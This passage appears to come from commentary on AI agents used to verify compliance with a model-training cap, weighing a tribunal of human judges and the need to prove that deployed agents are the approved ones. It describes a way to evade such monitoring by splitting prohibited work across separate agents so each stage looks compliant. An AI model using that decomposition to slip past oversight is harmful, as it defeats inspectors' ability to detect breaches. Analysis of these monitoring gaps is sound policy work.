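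The article's main remedy is a tribunal of human judges whose rulings all agents must follow. This would give every agent the same authority to consult, but the parties would still have to agree on the judges and accept rulings they dislike. They would also need proof that the agents in use were the ones inspectors had approved.

Even honest agents could miss a breach if a government divided the work among them. In the counting example, a separate agent could run each of the three stages and correctly find that its own stage stayed below the cap, even though the stages together produced a model that exceeded it.
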